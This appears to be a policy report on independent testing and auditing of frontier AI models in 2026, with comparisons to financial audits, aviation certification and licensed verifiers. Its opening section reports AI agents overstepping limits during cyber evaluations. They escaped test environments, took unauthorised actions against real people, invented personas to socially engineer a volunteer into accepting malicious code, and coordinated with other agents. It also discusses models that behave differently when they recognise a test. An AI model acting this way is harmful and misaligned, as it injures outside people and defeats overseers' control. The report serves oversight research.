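The UK institute had a similar problem, though it had deliberately allowed internet access to match what a human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left.

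Actions of this kind occurred in about 8 percent of AISI's runs and about 1 in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. The two rates don't measure the same risk, because AISI's agents all had open internet access and the agents in most of Anthropic's runs probably did not. Some of AISI's instructions also wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

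AISI's security team noticed the problem on July 28 through unusual network traffic, and the institute stopped the runs within about an hour. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, so at least one had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed either.

These incidents are a serious objection to giving more outsiders access to unprotected models, since each new test environment can go wrong. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake at Irregular, which said it had fixed the problems. However, keeping all testing in-house would not remove the danger, because the break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own testing. Anthropic was also partly responsible for the mistake at Irregular, and could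 have caught it by checking the environment or reading more transcripts.

The incidents also show why someone other than the developer should interpret the evidence. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment failures as well: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its view publicly, but its first interpretation was also the more comfortable one. Anthropic and AISI both planned independent reviews by METR. In July, Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts and let it query the relevant models.

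### Anthropic's terms for resuming

Anthropic stopped all cyber testing on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It resumed internal tests after a brief pause. By August 31, it had also resumed outside testing of unreleased models and asked every organisation testing them with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Most of these practices correspond to something that went wrong that summer.

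| What Anthropic asks of testers | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Block internet access by default, and confirm this before every evaluation | Irregular's environment was open without anyone realising |
| Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access | OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Models that couldn't reach their target went looking for others |
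| State limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" | Anthropic had made a false statement about the environment and set no limits on where to look |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds | Anthropic found the incidents up to three months late |

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. They are sensible, and their burden is small compared with the damage an escaped hacking agent could do. The monitoring also gives testers a better record of how a model got its results.

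The ban on internet access may cause tests to understate what a model could do for real attackers, though, since they can look things up and download tools. Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet, but works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong. AISI has reached much the same conclusion and now requires its staff to justify internet access each time.

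The pause also showed how much outside testing depends on the developer's consent. For several weeks, outsiders couldn't test the hacking skills of Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic had a good reason, but a developer could also block such testing for a bad reason.

### Two models against a hardened network

AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its trends report. Its 2026 cyber tests show how quickly the models were improving. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish a simulation of this kind, and that nobody was defending the network in either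 case.

The institute then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to obtain a form of the administrator's password for the research systems, without any hints. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

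Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ending early because of an unrelated fault. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 78 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, but the difference between 78 and 100 percent hardly matters to an attacker who can try again. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

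A setup error made the task easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a wrongly configured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details. In effect, AISI tested what the models could do after an attacker had gained a foothold, which is common in real attacks but not what it had meant to test. AISI plans to fix the error and test both starting points in the next version.

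The network was easier to attack than many real ones in other ways too. Automated security software protected its machines, but no security team monitored it. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. It had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. But the models had no internet access, and better tools or a bigger budget might have improved their results.

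AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is a reasonable claim about what the models can do on this network from this starting point, but it does not extend to attacks on real companies, because the router error and the missing defenders both made success easier. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

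Irregular also found a large improvement, using different tasks from AISI's. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success at finding and exploiting new flaws in real software and hardware rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. These results make it unlikely that the router error explains all of the improvement at AISI.

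### What happened to the releases

Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and that OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month. AISI published its findings on December 1. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but its customers could not read them until about two weeks after the launch.

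OpenAI had already given both Astra models its highest cyber rating, Critical, so AISI's result confirmed a danger the company had recognised. While preparing the first model, OpenAI had said that its early tests couldn't rule out that rating, and had expanded its testing of safeguards. The launch's safety depended mainly on those safeguards, which AISI had switched off for Zero Energy, so AISI's result doesn't show that OpenAI should have waited.

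None of these outside tests or reviews is known to have stopped or delayed a release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest case of a developer holding a model back, followed internal tests. In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its February risk report, but the report covered models already in use, and Anthropic is not known to have withdrawn any of them.

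This could mean that outside testers lack influence, that they have not yet found anything bad enough to justify stopping a launch, or that developers have quietly delayed releases in response to private warnings. To know which, the public would need to see a case where an outsider judged the safeguards inadequate before launch, and how the developer responded.

The evidence about fixes has a similar gap. The most detailed accounts of what changed, for gpt-oss and Anthropic's filters, came from the developers. Where testers published their own findings, as METR and AISI did, readers learn more about the problem but little about what the developer did next. Developers and testers could close this gap fairly easily by publishing the testers' recommendations with the developer's response to each, including those it rejected.

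## How far the comparison with financial auditing holds

Frontier AI testing has no settled rules on who may test, how much evidence is enough or what a favourable report means. Company auditors have worked on similar questions for far longer. *Auditing of AI* (2024) dates modern auditing to 1844, when a British act required directors to give investors audited accounts. Professional managers ran the large companies of the time, and shareholders needed a way to hold them to account.

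In 2024, Anthropic used the comparison narrowly, to describe a system in which private firms would run safety tests that the law requires but government agencies don't carry out, much as accounting firms audit other companies' books. Brundage and colleagues rely on it more heavily, citing financial auditing as evidence that outsiders can examine very sensitive information and publish conclusions that others trust. They also borrow its division of labour, in which private firms do the audits while public authorities set the rules and penalise bad work.

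### How a company audit works

Suppose a furniture maker reports a profit of $100 million. Its managers prepare the accounts under common accounting standards, which settle questions such as when a sale counts as income. An outside accounting firm then examines the accounts. According to the *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing*, a committee of the company's board hires the firm and oversees its work.

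Financial auditors can't check every transaction, so they take samples. They might match some sales to delivery notes, count stock in a warehouse and ask customers to confirm what they owe. They may also test internal controls, the routines that prevent or catch mistakes, such as a rule that nobody can both approve an invoice and pay it.

Financial auditors look for material errors, meaning errors large or important enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. *AS 2105*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), uses the Supreme Court's test: a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely think it significantly changed the overall picture. To plan their work, auditors must turn this test into a specific amount. A common rule of thumb is 5 percent of pre-tax profit, which is $5 million for a furniture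 maker with a pre-tax profit of $100 million.

Suppose auditors set a materiality limit of $5 million and find that a company has overvalued its inventory by $2 million and counted $4 million of next year's profit early. Neither error exceeds the limit alone, but together they overstate profit by $6 million. Auditors therefore have to look for errors well below the limit. A small sum can also be material because of what it reveals, such as a conflict of interest.

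If the managers correct the accounts, the auditors can give an unqualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. If the managers refuse, the auditors give a qualified or adverse opinion. If the auditors can't get enough evidence, they decline to give an opinion or resign.

### What an audit promises

An audit provides reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) defines as high but not absolute. Limited assurance takes less work and leaves a greater risk of a wrong conclusion. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of an international standard, applies both terms to subjects other than past accounts.

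After an audit, the firm states that the accounts are fair, whereas after a more limited review it states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that they are not. ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, quotes this second wording.

Auditors also distinguish error from fraud, which is intentional. If a clerk types the wrong figure, the correct delivery note is still in the file, but a manager who invents a sale can also forge the note. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* acknowledges that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to, and that an outside party may join the scheme and send them a false confirmation. Methods that catch errors can therefore miss fraud, even in a properly conducted audit.

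### The parts of an audit that AI testing lacks

Brundage and colleagues compare system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks and are written by its developer, to company accounts. They compare safety, security and compute-tracking measures to internal controls. The table extends the comparison to the rest of the audit.

| In a company audit | Nearest counterpart in AI testing | State in December 2026 |
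|---|---|---|
| Accounts that managers prepare | System cards and risk reports | Exists, but content varies by developer |
| Common accounting standards | Scaling policies, laws and industry codes | Missing: no agreed standard for a safe model |
| Materiality as an amount of money | Capability thresholds | Missing: no common unit |
| Samples of transactions | Reruns of some tests, samples of transcripts | Exists in some engagements |
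| Confirmation from banks and customers | Computing records from an outside supplier | Missing as a routine step |
| Tests of internal controls | Checks on security and release procedures | Partial |
| An opinion with a stated level of assurance | The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose | Proposed, with early examples |
| Registered auditors under legal independence rules | Firms, non-profits and government institutes | Missing: no general licence or independence law |
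| A regulator that inspects auditors | None | Missing |

Financial auditors can add two unrelated errors together because both are measured in dollars. AI testing has no common unit, so a tester who finds a jailbreak and a badly guarded server can't add them up.

Testers could instead call an error material if correcting it would change a decision. Heron's reported score on the network exercises, 2 of 40, was probably too low. That error would probably be material if the developer's policy required stricter safeguards at 5 of 40, but it might not be if the threshold were 30. This definition works only when a policy has clear thresholds, and many dangers have none.

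### Enron and the auditor's other income

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts in partnerships outside its own accounts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen was therefore checking arrangements it had helped design, and an objection could have cost it both kinds of income.

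Brundage and colleagues also present Enron as an example of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. That doesn't fit Andersen as a whole, since the $52 million from Enron was roughly 0.6 percent of its worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2001. The pressure was mainly on the partners and the Houston office that served Enron. This is more worrying for AI, because a firm with thousands of clients and a valuable reputation can still give in to one client if the people handling that account have too much to lose. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the shredding of Enron documents. The firm had already collapsed when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

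The obvious rule for AI is that nobody should audit safeguards they helped design. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining independence, the assessors' qualifications or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound, because two developers could both claim to have met the commitment after assessments of very different quality.

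Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requires the lead partner on each audit to rotate. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register audit firms, set standards, inspect audits and discipline auditors. Until then, the profession had largely regulated itself. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors.

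Oversight has not made weak financial audits rare. *An Investor Protection Call for a Commitment to Professional Skepticism*, a 2024 statement by the chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives a deficiency rate of 29 percent for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's 2020 inspections, 34 percent for 2021 and 40 percent for the latest round it covers. The rate is the share of inspected audits in which inspectors thought the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion. The accounts themselves may have been correct, and the board tends to pick riskier audits to inspect. Investors at least know the rate, whereas nobody can say how often AI testers reach conclusions on too little evidence, because nobody routinely inspects their work.

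### Wirecard and evidence from the wrong source

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion of the cash in its accounts probably didn't exist. It filed for insolvency within days. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, without checking directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. EY called the case an elaborate fraud involving several parties.

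Brundage and colleagues group Wirecard with Enron as a failure of auditor independence. But the facts about the missing cash point at least as strongly to a simpler problem, that the auditors accepted evidence from the wrong source. An auditor with no financial ties to Wirecard could have made the same mistake.

AI testers are even more exposed to it, since the developer usually supplies the model, the logs and the computing records. A dishonest developer could give them a safer model than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures, patterns in a model's behaviour that would let auditors check whether the tested model is the one being sold. For computing records, a cloud company could be the outside source, like the Singapore bank, if the developer rents its machines. A developer that owns its data centres has no such source, so auditors would need to inspect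 the hardware or its logs.

### What readers think an audit means

Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud. The profession calls this the expectations gap. It is partly a misunderstanding, but regulators and auditors also disagree about how much auditors should promise.

The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* stresses that auditors already have a duty to look for material fraud, and the PCAOB has considered revising its fraud standard. When the PCAOB proposed wider duties to look for illegal acts, the Center for Audit Quality, a US trade body, objected in a letter that the proposal would transform the auditor's role of giving reasonable assurance about past accounts (CAQ 2023).

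AI audits could easily produce a wider gap. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level, an auditor might conclude that it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks. This resembles the cautious wording of a limited review, but a customer may read it as "the model is safe". Stating the assurance level should help, as long as readers know what it means and the developer doesn't shorten the conclusion to "independently audited" in its advertising. Testers could require developers to quote the conclusion in full.

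Auditing also risks becoming a formality. *Auditing of AI* cites Michael Power, who described financial auditing in 1997 as a "ritual of verification". Brundage and colleagues say that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about box-checking that could miss larger problems. They want AI auditors to combine standard evidence with their own judgment about where the danger lies.

### Auditing before there are standards

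Financial auditors can call a company's accounts fair because accounting standards define what fair accounts look like. AI has no comparable standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed publications on audits of whole AI systems and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66 percent of the audits were concepts or proposals, and most lacked an external, independent auditor. The review concludes that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits. It covered AI systems in general, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier models.

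One reply is that assurance doesn't require accounting standards. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can measure almost any subject against suitable criteria. A developer's scaling policy could supply such criteria, though their weakness is that the developer wrote them.

The history of financial auditing also gives the comparison some support. Britain required audits in 1844, long before it had common accounting standards, and early AI audits could likewise reveal what future standards need to settle. Until those standards exist, readers will have trouble comparing one developer's audit with another's.

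### Forecasts of harm

Accounts mainly record what has already happened, so an auditor can check them by, for example, counting the chairs in a warehouse. Testers can't check a safety claim in the same way because it predicts what people and models will do, including attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Financial accounts also contain forecasts, so the contrast with AI testing is less sharp than it looks. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will fail, and its auditors have to judge whether the estimate is reasonable. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires most audit reports to discuss any matters that called for especially difficult judgments, and the PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one. AI auditors could start discussing such matters in their reports immediately.

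A bank's auditors soon learn whether its forecasts were accurate. If the bank expected 200 of 10,000 loans to fail and 400 do, the auditors can be more sceptical the following year. Forecasts of rare catastrophes get almost no such feedback. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 50, there is still an 82 percent chance that ten years will pass without one, and the developer's estimate will appear to have been right.

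Financial auditors can't confirm that a company will survive, but they add a warning to their report if they have substantial doubt that it will. The absence of a warning doesn't guarantee survival. AI auditors could similarly report serious doubts about a safety argument, as METR did about Anthropic's February risk report, without certifying that a model is safe.

A lot of AI auditing also involves checking records to see whether the company ran a test, followed its release procedure or kept a required filter switched on. Financial auditing methods suit these questions well.

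### A subject that changes and can recognise a test

The furniture maker's balance sheet for December 31 doesn't go out of date as a record of that day, but a finding about Heron's filters may be obsolete a week later. Audits of internal controls partly address this problem. If auditors establish that the developer reliably retests its filters after every change and withdraws changes that fail, that conclusion can still hold after the filters change.

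Desai describes a new service for AI agents that combines an examination of controls with quarterly technical tests. Quarterly tests alone would miss many updates to a product that changes weekly, so the controls have to cover the time between tests.

Financial auditors also know that people may prepare for an inspection. AS 2401 suggests counting stock without warning and checking whether boxes are stacked in hollow squares to make the stock look larger than it is. AI testers could use ordinary customer accounts at times the developer doesn't know about. This would help expose a developer that gives official testers a more cautious version of its product.

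An audit-style inspection would be less effective against a model that recognises tests from their content, because the model can change its behaviour during the inspection. Financial auditing has no real equivalent of this problem, since hidden stock stays where it is when the auditor arrives.

Independence is also harder to define when auditors use AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that professional codes treat independence as a matter of people and money. An auditor could satisfy those codes and still use an AI grader from the same model family as the system it is testing. The two could share blind spots, and models tend to prefer their own outputs. The paper proposes grading independence instead of simply declaring it. At a minimum, auditors should disclose which models they used.

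### Few clients and few experts

Enron's fees made up less than 1 percent of the revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. An AI testing firm with six equal clients would get about 17 percent of its revenue from each. There are too few frontier developers for a specialist firm to spread its income across hundreds of clients. A firm that also audits other industries could do so, but the partners responsible for a large AI client might still feel pressure to keep it, as Andersen's partners did with Enron.

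Expertise is scarce as well. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that AI auditors can reuse much of the existing training and standards on evidence, risk and quality control if they add technical training. This would save time on some of the work, but an accountant who is good at weighing evidence can't tell whether a model's answer about a virus is dangerous, so audit teams would also need biologists and security researchers.

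Brundage and colleagues expect demand to produce more auditors eventually, as it did in product testing. That is plausible over the long run, but frontier AI may need them much sooner than other industries did.

### Aircraft and consumer products

Aviation regulation is a better comparison than financial auditing for deciding whether to release a product. A regulator approves an aircraft's design before airlines carry passengers in it, so it has to judge future safety. It can also ground the aircraft if the design proves dangerous.

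The Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, shows how self-certification can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification, and Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing self-certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39 percent of employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. An AI developer's in-house testers are in a similar position to Boeing's employees when their employer wants to launch a model.

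The Boeing case also involved a change that a safety review missed. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that, in its safety analysis, Boeing put the distance that the flight-control software at the centre of the crashes could move part of the tail at 0.6 degrees at a time, but the version in service could move it by 2.5 degrees. Frontier models change far more often than aircraft, and engineers understand their behaviour much less well, so a single approval before release would be even less adequate for them.

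Product testing suits narrower claims that a laboratory can check repeatedly, such as whether Heron's filters block a fixed list of known attacks. Manufacturers pay organisations like Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on 22 billion products a year, to test goods against published standards. In the European Union, makers of many products can declare for themselves that their products comply with the rules, but they must test the products, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility. For riskier products, an accredited outside body must check the declaration. A similar division could spare developers of low-risk AI the cost of a full audit.

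The comparison weakens when people are trying to defeat the safeguards. A laboratory can learn a lot about a thousand toasters by testing one, but a model's resistance to known jailbreaks is weaker evidence that it will resist new ones. Recalls also differ. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers much faster than a manufacturer can collect faulty toasters, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published.

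## Who would do the testing, and who would oversee them

Proposals for testing frontier AI borrow from aviation, where aircraft makers answer to a government agency; from accounting, where companies pay private firms to audit their accounts; and from consumer goods, where makers of products such as toasters send them to testing laboratories. In a 2024 post, Anthropic called for a mix of private companies, universities and governments. Most later proposals put one kind of organisation in charge.

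The table compares six candidates. Its entries are rough judgments, since some of these bodies don't exist yet.

| | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Access to secrets | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong in Britain, thinner elsewhere | No products to sell, but exposed to politics | Depends on hiring rules | Best for classified information | High at home, lower abroad |
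| Private and non-profit auditors under public oversight | Strong, but in a few small groups | At risk if they have few clients | Fast | Good for company secrets | Depends on the overseer |
| Universities | Broad, with deep specialists | Fairly good | Slow | Weak, because academics need to publish | High |
| Licensed verifiers competing for clients | Unproven | Weak, because clients can switch | Fast | Good for company secrets | Depends on who grants the licence |
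| Industry-backed standards body | Strong, if it pays industry salaries | Weak, if its members control it | Fast once it exists | Good, if government agencies cooperate | Needs government backing |
| International consortium | Widest pool | Hard for one company or state to control | Slow | Poor, because states guard their secrets | Highest, if the main AI powers join |

### Government institutes

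Government testers have no AI products to sell, and they can work with classified information that private testers rarely see. Britain has also shown that a government can hire the necessary experts. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, the institute got another £120 million in the autumn budget, an increase techUK had asked for.

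CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, has substantially fewer resources. The policy analyst Anton Leicht wrote in September 2026 that CAISI has talented staff but is caught up in the politics of the Commerce Department and seems unlikely to have the administration's full trust. Several parts of the US government want to run AI policy. If the government built expertise in one of them and another won control, much of that expertise could be wasted.

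Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could build and keep enough expertise, or adapt to new models quickly enough. AISI is a partial counterexample, since it built its Zero Energy test in five months. They also argue that having even a very competent government carry out the audits would concentrate a lot of power in one institution, because governments will already regulate AI and make national security policy about it.

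Governments also have their own interests. Britain wants to build up its AI industry, and techUK reports that a new government biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. This support isn't for AISI, but it gives the government a reason not to offend the two companies. AISI also gets early access to models by collaborating with developers, so it needs their goodwill even though it is a public body.

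### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and non-profits to carry out most audits under rules that governments set and enforce, as in financial auditing. Private organisations can pay more than governments and change their methods faster. But Brundage and colleagues think a purely private system would be inadequate, because audits could become a formality without public enforcement.

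Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on standards for audits but doesn't carry out audits. This separation is sensible because an organisation that wrote the standards and sold audits would gain from standards that favoured its own methods. AVERI has no official power, so its work matters only if auditors, developers or governments adopt it. It is also close to the testers, having founded the AI Evaluator Forum with METR, SecureBio and others.

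Leicht wants the US government to give third-party testers two jobs. They would investigate incidents, and a few of them would work permanently inside each developer, where they could follow staff messages, read logs and ask to speak to executives. Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions made long before a release, such as how to set up a training run, and that testers who arrive once the model is finished are too late to influence those decisions.

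Leicht considers such close observation too intrusive for government officials to carry out, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's practice of placing people inside companies. Testers such as METR already get on well with developers' safety teams, who might stop talking freely if someone from an intelligence agency joined the conversation.

Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress would pass one in time, so the minimum version of the plan doesn't require one. The White House would tell developers to admit the testers, and after an incident an official could phone a company and ask it to let them investigate. Leicht admits that this is an objectionable way to govern but thinks it may be the only one available. It would be quick, but the White House could also cancel inspections by phone, or order them only for companies it dislikes. If the public came to see the testers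 as the administration's agents, the testers would lose much of the legitimacy that outside testing is supposed to provide.

### Universities

Universities have many people with the technical skills for audits, and Brundage and colleagues think this pool is too large to ignore. They suggest training graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors to work on audits alongside their research, which would give them extra income and experience.

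Academics would find it harder to lead an audit. Their careers depend on publishing, but much of what an auditor sees must stay secret. A developer may also want results within three weeks during term, when academics are teaching. Many students who are good at this work will want jobs at the companies they would be auditing. Universities therefore seem most useful for developing new test methods and supplying specialists, such as virologists, to audit teams led by others.

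### Licensed verifiers and the state legislatures

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government approves to judge AI systems. In the fullest version, the government sets a goal, such as an acceptable level of risk, and the verifiers work out how to test whether systems meet it and compete for developers' business. Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored SB 813, a California bill based on the idea.

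Verifiers could update their methods much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and competition might make tests cheaper and better. But developers might choose the most lenient verifier. The government could take away that verifier's licence, but it would first have to recognise the leniency, which requires some of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the private sector.

The plan shrank over successive drafts of the bill, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Under the first draft, the attorney general would have approved verifiers for three years at a time. The verifiers could have certified models and withdrawn certificates, and a certified developer would have had some protection in court if its model hurt someone. By the summer of 2026, the bill instead proposed a seven-person state commission to write standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people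 could have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI.

The final law, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, omits both the commission and the court protection. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text, a state agency must publish criteria for approving verifiers and procedures for suspending them by January 1, 2028. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law the first of its kind in the nation, but for now the law mostly requires the state to work out what makes a good verifier.

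Stronger proposals have had mixed success. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, despite repeated attempts. For example, a draft of the state's 2025 frontier AI law would have required large developers to get annual audits, but the final version dropped the requirement.

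The Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to hire outside auditors every year, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. California, by contrast, is preparing to approve auditors that no developer has to use. The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

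Under the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, CAISI would license verifiers and could suspend them, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. Virginia has passed a law that only requires a state commission to study whether a framework for verifiers is feasible, according to PolicyRisk.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

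The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Start-up and university models that scored below the threshold would be exempt. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Staff would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. They would work on national security with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, which would help with classified information. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become compulsory.

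The heads of the leading companies agree on much of this. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, and bodies that set standards and certify compliance. Amodei's proposal is different, though. In June, he compared frontier AI to aircraft and called for compulsory tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. Anthropic's accompanying framework suggested that the government explore licensing the testers.

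A permanent body would have some advantages over testers hired for each model. It could prepare its tests in advance, which matters because 30 days is about 21 working days, barely more than the EU code's minimum. It could also compare all developers using the same methods and pay well enough to attract experts.

Its independence is more doubtful. Hassabis would have the body develop its first tests in consultation with the developers and create its own secret ones later, so developers would initially know a lot about the tests. The comparison with FINRA also works less well for a small industry. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so a single firm rarely has much influence. A body with six main funders would be hurt by the loss of any one of them, and all six might want easy tests or rules that burden newcomers. Independent board members would help, especially if they held a majority,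 but Hassabis doesn't say how many seats they would get.

Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee the new body. One reason to choose the SEC is that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations of this kind. It would still need people who could judge whether a biology test was sound.

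Hassabis told Axios in July that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). By September, Leicht reported that many observers expected it either not to be created or to be fairly ineffective, with little power to enforce its standards. Leicht thinks a well-designed version could still be a good place for third-party testers. Under that design, industry would agree on standards with government guidance, and the testers would audit against them. Hassabis's plan is compatible with this, since it would encourage outside auditors to help with assessments.

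### An international consortium

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues made an early proposal for developers and outside evaluators to join one international organisation. They worried that there were too few kinds of evaluator, and that evaluators' efforts were badly distributed and their incentives poor. Those problems remain, but governments have so far built a much looser arrangement.

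In 2024, governments set up a network of AI safety institutes whose members include nine countries and the European Commission. In July 2025, all of these members except the United States announced a joint test of AI agents. The network lets governments compare methods, but it can't require a developer to hand over a model. Brundage and colleagues do not list China among its members.

The same paper also reports no known outside tests of Chinese models before release. There are legal barriers on both sides. China restricts the transfer of important data abroad, while the United States can block deals that would give certain countries access to AI technology. A single international tester would therefore need agreements between governments that don't trust each other. Hassabis hopes an American body would lead to shared international standards, which may be more realistic than a single tester.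 But other countries would have good reason to distrust standards written by a US body funded by American companies.

### A few hundred specialists and six main clients

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety tests. METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. All the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum were in the United States or Britain. These groups may have grown since, but Leicht wrote in September that METR was the closest thing to a complete investigator and that Apollo was "getting there".

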